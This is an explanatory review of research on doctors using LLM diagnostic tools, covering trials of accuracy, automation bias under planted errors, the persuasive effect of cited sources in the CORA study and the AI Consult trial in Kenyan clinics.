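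A less interesting explanation is that GPT-4 did help, but too little for a trial of 50 doctors to show. The first large meta-analysis makes this quite plausible. Feuerriegel and colleagues, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies from January 2020 to June 2025 with 498 physicians in total. They found that LLMs improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 on a scale called Hedges' g, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.29. Hedges' g measures a difference in standard deviations, that is, relative to how widely the scores vary. To convert it into points on a particular test:

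gain in points = g × standard deviation of the scores

Goh and colleagues planned their trial assuming a standard deviation of 16.2 points. On that assumption, a g of 0.20 is a gain of about 3 points, close to the 2 points they observed. They designed the trial to detect a gain of 8 points, so it would usually miss a gain of 3. The 2024 result and the pooled result are therefore compatible. Neither explains why the doctors remained so far below GPT-4 alone, so the other explanations are still needed.

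### Newer studies

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, covers other work besides diagnosis. Doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone. In the three studies that measured time, AI made no overall difference, although the interval runs from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. LLMs improved the quality of medical documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

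How much an LLM helps probably depends on what the user already knows. Two recent trials in rheumatology, which deals with diseases of the joints and immune system, had very different results. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a European medical LLM. Users with access to it spent less time on each case, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

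Among the 68 students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, by contrast, those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with an LLM got the diagnosis right, and none of those without one did. The tools and cases differed between the studies, so the participants' knowledge may not be the only reason the results differ. But people who have never thought of a disease stand to gain the most when an LLM names it, even though they are the least able to check the suggestion.

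The most prominent recent study, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The December 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The *Science* version dropped the word "superhuman", and by the time it was published, o1 was already an old model.

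The study's most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The researchers asked o1 and two attending physicians for a diagnosis at three stages: when the patient arrived, when a doctor first saw the patient, and when the patient was admitted to the hospital. Reviewers graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At the arrival stage, o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42) for the two physicians, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

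The lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient whose records mentioned lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model correctly suspected that this was causing the patient's illness.

These cases are more convincing than vignettes because they used records from routine care that nobody had tidied into test questions. But o1 worked only from text, as Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis* (2026) points out, while a doctor in an emergency department can also see that a patient is grey and sweating. The physicians in the experiment also had only the text, so the results may understate what they can do at the bedside.

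The study also found that o1 beat physicians by 55 percentage points on Grey Matters, a set of written cases about patient care, but this result is more doubtful. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd argues that the gap can't be cleanly attributed to a better model. The title suggests the same weakness as in the 2024 trial's marking scheme, where an answer that lists more can score higher without showing better judgement.

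The *Science* study compared o1 with doctors but didn't test whether doctors did better with o1 than without it, so it shows that the advice could be worth having, but not that doctors would use it well. Trials in real care are still rare. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to search for clinical evaluations of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025 and found 4,609. Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

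## The Lahore trials: doctors given wrong advice

The doctors in the Stanford and Harvard trials worked with the advice GPT-4 gave, which was usually good. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences and three medical institutions in Pakistan planted errors in a model's advice to find out what doctors do when it is wrong. In their first trial, doctors who got flawed advice in half their cases scored 14 points lower than doctors who got sound advice in every case. In the second trial, a reminder of the model's accuracy and a colour-coded warning raised scores by 7.6 points, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice.

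### The first trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in which 44 physicians took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or rely on conventional resources.

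The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes the errors as clinically significant and says that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

*Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), the trial's registration, sets out a marking scheme that closely resembles the one Goh and colleagues used. A physician could lose points several times for following one bad recommendation, because someone who accepts the wrong diagnosis will probably also list the wrong findings and order the wrong tests.

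| Measure | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole fall came from the other three:

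fall on the flawed cases = 14.0 × 6/3 = 28 points

The same calculation gives a confidence interval of 17 to 39 points and a fall of about 37 points in the accuracy of the top diagnosis. With the unadjusted scores, which are 11.6 points apart, the fall on the flawed cases is 23 points. Some physicians never looked at ChatGPT's advice, so its errors can't have misled them. If 70% consulted it and only they were affected, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points (28 divided by 0.7).

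The errors do not seem to have affected all the doctors equally. The standard deviation of the scores was 19.7 points in the group given sound advice and 30.5 in the group given advice with errors, as one would expect if the errors ruined some answers and left others intact.

The figure of 28 points would be wrong if the planted errors also affected how physicians handled the sound cases. A physician who catches a mistake in her second case may distrust good advice in her third and lose points there. Part of the 14-point fall would then come from under-reliance, and the fall on the flawed cases would be smaller than 28 points. But catching a mistake could also make her more careful and improve her later answers, and then the fall on the flawed cases would be larger than 28 points.

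This trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with an unreliable tool do worse than doctors with none. Wrong advice predictably led to lower scores than right advice, but the size of the fall is informative because reading the recommendations was optional and everyone had learned that LLMs make mistakes. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

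### Training and deciding first

Twenty hours of training is a lot to ask of a working doctor, and it did not prevent the fall, though it may have reduced it. Both groups took the course, so we can't tell how untrained physicians would have done. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 participants had AI training. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of the doctors and the same flawed advice to all of them.

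Another possible remedy is to have doctors decide before they see the advice, as some did in Everett and colleagues' trial, but they may still change their minds easily. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, physicians first prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and then saw the doses an AI system suggested. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. Some of the suggestions were safe and others unsafe, so many of these changes may have been improvements, but the software still influenced doctors who had already chosen a dose.

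### A reminder and a traffic light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted the second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, as a preprint in June 2026. This time all 72 physicians, who again had AI training, could consult flawed advice from ChatGPT-5.1 in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured signal.

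According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the software chooses the colour by averaging how confident Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each say they are in the recommendation. The signal is red if this average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 85% and 60%, the average would be 80% and the signal would be red. Ratings of 98%, 95% and 92% would produce an orange signal. Green requires complete certainty from all three models, and even then the physician sees a standard safety warning.

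Physicians with the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both together, so it can't show which helped. The signals seem more promising, because a reminder that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time applies equally to good and bad advice. It can make a doctor more cautious but can't help her identify which recommendation to doubt.

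It is also unclear whether the signals reduced overreliance, because the 7.6 points are an average over flawed and sound cases. Very different effects could produce the same average, as these hypothetical examples show:

| Change on flawed cases | Change on sound cases | Average with errors in 50% of cases | Average with errors in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
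| +25.2 | −10.0 | +7.6 | −8.2 |

In the first row, physicians reject more bad advice and treat good advice as before. In the second, the signals also lead them to accept more good advice. In the third, they become suspicious of all advice, which helps when half of it is wrong but would do harm with a tool that is usually right. The average doesn't show which of these happened. Qazi and colleagues plan to release the data when a journal publishes the paper, and anyone could then compare the flawed and sound cases.

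The signals may also have worked better in this trial than they would in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations it might never have made. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well rate it highly, and the other two models may share the mistake. That would leave the signal orange or green. Ratings from models made by other companies should help, as cross-checking did on NOHARM, but only when those models detect the mistake.

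### Explanations

A tool can also give its reasons, so that the doctor can judge whether they make sense. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this on 101 US radiologists in an experiment published in 2026. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different format:

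- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and added no others. The ranges in the last two columns of the table below depend on whether the explanation was also right. When applied to the list, "right" and "wrong" refer to its first diagnosis.

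| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no reasoning.

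The step-by-step format may have done better partly because its advice was more often correct. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly when asked to reason in steps, compared with 15 when asked for a single diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. They point out that this excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

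The list had the worst effect. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Even so, most radiologists whose list began with a wrong diagnosis gave that diagnosis as their own. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. A surgeon who asks for the causes of a patient's confusion and gets five plausible answers may not think of a sixth. Doctors have the same difficulty with omissions in a treatment plan.

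These percentages come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the wrong cases differed between formats. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without AI, so agreeing with a wrong diagnosis isn't always overreliance. The radiologists' impressions would still be a poor guide to choosing a format, since all three groups found the advice about equally helpful.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

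The doctors in the Lahore trials never learned what happened to the patients in the vignettes. In real care, a doctor who follows bad advice may stop trusting the tool after seeing that patients don't improve. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from outcomes in this way.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

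In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others.

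The label looked correct because it influenced who got the drug. At those treatment rates, one can expect about 65% of the patients labelled highly sensitive to recover, and about 48% of the others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who compares the two groups will conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she has to compare only the patients who got the drug, of whom 70% recovered in each group.

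In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was 0 for both. The higher rating is close to the 70% recovery rate, so some physicians may have rated how often treated patients recovered rather than how much the drug contributed. Physicians also had, on average, only six or seven untreated patients in the highly sensitive group for comparison.

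The tendency probably isn't specific to AI. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vinas and colleagues got the same result from members of the public without saying that the labels came from AI. In the new study's first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI didn't significantly affect how often they gave the drug.

It may even have been reasonable to trust the labels, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and had no warning that the system might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference to an established system. In practice a doctor knows more about her patients but gets worse feedback than these physicians did. Outcomes may take months to appear, and patients may go elsewhere. If a resident leaves out a needed drug on the tool's advice and the patient has a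 stroke two years later, the resident may never hear of it.

### Frequent errors and rare ones

One objection to both Lahore trials is that no doctor would keep using a tool that gave seriously wrong advice in half of all cases. Even the worst system on NOHARM made potentially severe errors in about a quarter of cases. The 14-point fall is therefore not an estimate of how much AI errors would lower doctors' scores in practice. If a tool were wrong in 5% of cases and each error lowered the score for that case by 28 points, the average score would fall by 1.4 points.

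The researchers needed to plant many errors to measure their effect. The 22 physicians in the flawed group handled 132 cases, of which 66 contained an error. An error rate of 5% would have produced only about seven flawed cases, which is far too few. It is therefore more useful to ask whether performance would fall as much on each flawed case if errors were rare.

Rare errors could be harder to catch because checking seems less worthwhile. If a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, a doctor whose tool is wrong half the time spends four minutes on checks for every error she finds. If the tool is wrong in one answer out of 50, she spends 100 minutes. She will probably stop checking long before that, especially after weeks of good answers. Doctors in a trial may also be more alert than usual because they know someone will mark their work.

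A mammography study described in *Augmentation or erosion* fits this explanation. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Both drops are larger than the estimated 28-point drop in Lahore, although fewer of the ratings were wrong. But the tasks were so different that the rarity of the errors may not explain the larger drops.

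In some ways, rare errors could also be easier to catch. A doctor who has asked about the same antibiotic 30 times and always seen the same dose will probably notice when the tool suggests twice as much. If most advice is sound, she also has more time to check a recommendation that seems odd. The Lahore physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and half the advice needed correcting. These advantages mostly apply to familiar questions, though, and doctors often use such tools for unfamiliar ones.

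Automatic warnings become less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a signal turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 100 recommendations are wrong, it gives 45 justified warnings and 5 false alarms. If only five are wrong, it gives four or five justified warnings and nine or ten false alarms. A doctor who finds that about two out of three warnings are false may start to ignore them, as many already do with drug alerts.

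None of these studies varied how often the advice was wrong while keeping the cases the same. A trial could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same flawed recommendation, one group after 19 sound answers and the other after a mix of sound and flawed ones. If the first group followed it more often, the Lahore trials would have underestimated the danger of each error in a tool that is usually right.

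## The CORA study: how citations change a doctor's mind

In the first Lahore trial, doctors got flawed advice without sources. Tools such as OpenEvidence show their references, which should help doctors catch mistakes. Chanda and colleagues studied how doctors use such references in CORA, their RAG system for dermatology, and posted the results as a preprint in August 2026. Physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers and sources. But when CORA gave a wrong answer that one of its sources seemed to support, most physicians who had initially answered correctly abandoned their answer.

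### How the study worked

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and all worked in dermatology. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Every question had three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. She saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer.
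3. She kept her own answer or changed it.

The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The researchers asked the physicians to rate the passages regardless of whether they thought CORA was right, and repeated this instruction above every rating. They also made checking easy by providing at most five passages per question and using software to highlight the relevant sentences. A doctor who uses OpenEvidence between appointments gets far more references and doesn't have to open any of them.

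With CORA, 37 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones.

### Two measures of reliance

When the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment agreed with a wrong diagnosis, it was unclear whether GPT-4 had misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this problem by having people answer before they see the advice. They then count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right, but not both. This gives two measures:

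- Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong answers that she corrects when the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong.

A doctor who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Perfect judgement would give 100% on both. The physicians in the CORA study scored 64.3% on AI reliance and 64.6% on self-reliance, so they did not follow CORA blindly.

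The table below shows where these figures come from. The two middle rows use counts from the preprint, and the other two follow from its totals.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Underreliance on CORA led to far more wrong answers than overreliance did. The physicians stuck to a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. They would have scored 87.5% if they had adopted every answer CORA gave, and 94% if they had always known whether to believe CORA's answer or their own.

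In six other cases, physicians seem to have abandoned a correct answer even though CORA agreed with it. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these cases, which may have been accidental errors.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. The last row of the table suggests that this effect was small, because no physician found the right answer when CORA had also missed it. But those 44 cases were probably harder, and CORA's wrong answer may have confirmed the physician's own.

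*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, describes this pair of measures as one of three main approaches and finds limited research on how valid they are across different fields. One weakness is that both measures require people to commit to an answer first. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may cling to their first guess. A surgeon who asks OpenEvidence about an unfamiliar drug may have no initial answer of his own, so he might accept both good and bad advice more readily than these physicians did.

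### What apparent support changed

The physicians behaved very differently depending on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: corrected her answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

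The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and each one shifts a percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. They don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

When a passage seemed to support CORA, physicians gave up their own answer in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, so they were not much more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues call this problem "grounding miscalibration", meaning that the evidence seems to support an answer that isn't reliably correct.

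Still, it was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to apparent support. In 144 cases, a passage seemed to support CORA and only one of CORA and the physician was right. CORA was right in 121 of them. The results were similar in a separate analysis of 192 questions, each rated by three physicians. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters saw a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others.

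The physicians may have been too suspicious when they saw no support. In those cases, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians mostly kept their own answers, so they avoided 23 mistakes but missed 33 corrections. A doctor who rejects every answer without a convincing source will therefore avoid some errors but can miss even more corrections.

### When advice helps on average

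Whether advice raises a doctor's accuracy depends on how often only the AI is right, how often only the doctor is right, and what she does in each case:

net gain = (cases where only the AI is right × relative AI reliance) − (cases where only the doctor is right × (1 − relative self-reliance))

The advice therefore helps on average when

cases where only the AI is right / cases where only the doctor is right > (1 − relative self-reliance) / relative AI reliance

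In the CORA study, the left-hand side is 171 / 48, or about 3.6, and the right-hand side is 0.354 / 0.643, or 0.55, so the advice helped by a wide margin. It helped even when a passage seemed to support CORA, because physicians corrected 93 wrong answers in those cases and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Across all 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 errors and made 23 that they had not made alone, a net gain of 87 right answers, or 11.8% of decisions.

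The same tool can lower the accuracy of a doctor who makes few errors, because it has less to correct and can lead her to change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a doctor answers 95% of questions correctly and relies on CORA as these physicians did. Out of 1,000 questions, she gets 50 wrong. CORA is right on about 44 of these, and she corrects 28. Of the 950 she gets right, CORA is wrong on about 119, and she changes 42 of those answers to wrong ones. The table compares her with two less accurate doctors.

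| Accuracy without AI | Errors corrected per 1,000 | Right answers lost per 1,000 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 169 | 31 | +138 |
| 90% | 56 | 40 | +16 |
| 95% | 28 | 42 | −14 |

The break-even point is an accuracy of about 93%. The calculation assumes that CORA is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the doctor is, and that good doctors accept bad advice as often as others. Neither assumption is quite true, because CORA and the physicians tended to miss the same questions, and a doctor who knows the subject well may be harder to mislead. Physicians at every level of experience improved in the study. But the average physician got 29% of the questions wrong, which left much more room for improvement than a dermatologist has when she asks about a disease she treats every day.

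The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. CORA would have done more harm than good if each lost answer did more than 4.8 times as much harm as each correction did good (110 / 23). That could happen if the corrections mostly concerned the choice of eczema cream and the lost answers included melanomas. The examination questions don't show how the errors would have affected patients.

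A rise in accuracy is also weak evidence that doctors can tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can rise simply because people follow the AI more often. If the physicians had been equally likely to switch whether CORA was right or wrong, at a rate of 64.3% in the cases where only one of them was right, they would still have corrected 110 answers. They would have lost about 31 of the 48 answers that they had right and CORA had wrong, instead of 17, but their accuracy would still have risen by about 10 points, nearly as much as it did.

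Chanda and colleagues therefore want evaluations to report separately on cases where the doctor and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong. This would be a big change, because in a review they cite, more than 95% of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare used accuracy as the primary measure.

### Whether the citations caused the switches

Each physician saw CORA's answer and then rated how well it was supported. The researchers did not randomly vary which answers would seem well supported. A physician who had guessed may be more easily convinced by a passage than one who was certain, and she would also be more likely to switch answers even without a passage. Her uncertainty could therefore explain both the rating and the switch. Physicians also often disagreed about whether a particular passage supported the answer, so the ratings depend partly on who gave them.

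An experiment on people without medical training gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five, with links that were either relevant or taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when the links were random, though relevant links raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. However, these participants only rated their trust, while the physicians in the CORA study changed their answers.

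Studies of other kinds of justification have had mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI. When the software highlighted the words behind its answer, people corrected 38.9% of their errors, compared with 29.6% without highlighting, and kept their right answers about as often. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice, as in the CORA study.

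A dermatology study led by Xuhai Xu compared doctors with lay people. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế* reports that wrong AI output misled the doctors less, and that they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction without a long explanation. Together, these studies make it plausible that a source that seems to support a wrong answer can persuade a doctor to accept it, but they don't show how often this happens. To measure that, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, or with no source.

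Some features of the CORA study probably made the passages more influential than they would be in practice. On multiple-choice questions, CORA's LLM returned only the letter of its answer, so physicians had no reasoning to judge apart from the passages. OpenEvidence writes a summary, in which a doctor might notice a mistake. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the source's reputation. Showing the names could make a weak passage from a famous source more persuasive, but it would also let doctors discount a poor source.

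CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic can run on its own computers, so patient records can stay there. With this model, CORA was wrong on about 13% of the eligible questions, compared with 7% of a largely overlapping set when it used GPT-5. A better model would mislead doctors less often, but the study can't show whether they would resist its rarer mistakes just as well. The study also used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence. In routine use, a tool will sometimes have to answer from weaker evidence.

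The physicians were specialists answering questions in their own field, so they should be better than most doctors at spotting a source that doesn't fit. Surgeons and residents who ask about unfamiliar conditions may do worse. On the other hand, dermatologists normally examine the skin, and with only a written question they lack much of the evidence they would use to contradict a wrong answer.

### What a visible source lets a doctor check

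Showing sources is useful because a doctor can't look inside an LLM, but she can read the passage an answer cites and check whether the answer follows from it. US rules on medical software also give weight to the doctor's ability to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that sources may reduce overreliance if people click on them to verify the answer, but may increase it if people take them as a sign of credibility and don't open them.

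In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), although they only had to point the mouse at a number to see the web address. Those who checked also trusted the answers less. Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence relied less on the AI, while those who used its explanations relied on it more. Neither result proves that checking makes people more careful, since sceptical people are probably more likely to check.

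The CORA study is more worrying because the physicians had to rate every passage before they could change an answer, and they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong but seemed to have support. Telling doctors to read the sources may therefore not be enough, even if the sources are real, as OpenEvidence's almost always seem to be.

A cited passage can be accurate and relevant without showing that a treatment suits the patient. Suppose a woman who is five months pregnant has rosacea with pustules, and her family doctor plans to prescribe azelaic acid gel. A tool recommends doxycycline tablets instead and cites a guideline that says they work well for this form of rosacea. That is true for most patients, but doctors avoid doxycycline at this stage of pregnancy because it can discolour the child's teeth, and the passage doesn't mention pregnancy. A dermatologist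 would probably notice the omission. A doctor who seldom prescribes the drug might see that the passage matches the disease and the recommended treatment, and change her plan.

In the view of Chanda and colleagues, the display of citations made wrong answers look well founded, and the physicians' judgement of the passages was not to blame. They hold that no source could have supported those answers. That claim is true only if the source and the official answer to the examination question are both correct. If a guideline is wrong or out of date, even a perfect reading of it leads to the wrong treatment. The official answer can also be older than the guideline, in which case a physician who switched may have been right.

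Chanda and colleagues suggest three changes to such tools: a warning when the search found little, a label that separates sources that prove the answer from those that only match its subject, and a compulsory check before the doctor revises her answer. An accurate label would help most, but an LLM would probably have to assign it and could make the same mistake as the doctor. The physicians in the study already had a compulsory check, but they only had to judge whether the passage supported CORA's answer, not whether it gave any reason to reject their own.

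That second question might work better, though none of these studies tested it. It would rule out the rosacea passage, because evidence that doxycycline works is no reason to stop using azelaic acid. A doctor looking for such a reason would have to compare the two drugs for this patient, and would be more likely to think of the pregnancy.

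## AI Consult in Kenya: a trial with patients

The doctors in the CORA, Lahore and Stanford studies answered written questions, so their decisions could not affect patients. AI Consult is an LLM program that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at the clinics of Penda Health, a social enterprise in and around Nairobi. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not establish that their patients did better. The clinicians often failed to act on the most serious warnings, although most of these were sound.

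### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers in Kenya study for three years and then work under supervision for a year, after which they can diagnose and prescribe on their own. They provide much of the country's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

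A doctor who uses OpenEvidence first has to realise that she has a question. AI Consult doesn't depend on that, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain. Whenever a clinical officer fills in part of the electronic record, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds a fixed instruction with a summary of Kenyan guidelines, details of Penda's own protocols and examples of mild and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

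- Green is a tick that means the model found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell for a moderate problem, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for a problem that could endanger the patient. The clinician has to acknowledge it before she continues, but she can keep her plan.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how AI Consult helped Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then she got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

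AI Consult therefore looks for omissions in the clinician's plan, which are hard for her to notice herself. But it can only work with what she has typed. If nobody had recorded the boy's heart rate, the model would have had no reason to mention his heart. The model is also instructed to give a reason but not sources, so a clinician who doubts an alert has to judge it by that reason, her own knowledge and the patient in front of her.

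### The 2025 study

In January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits up to mid-April, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the other. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians who knew nothing about the study read the notes and marked errors that mattered clinically. The main results cover visits from 1 March onward.

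| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

The last two columns together also give the error rates themselves:

error rate without AI = (1 / visits per error avoided) / relative reduction

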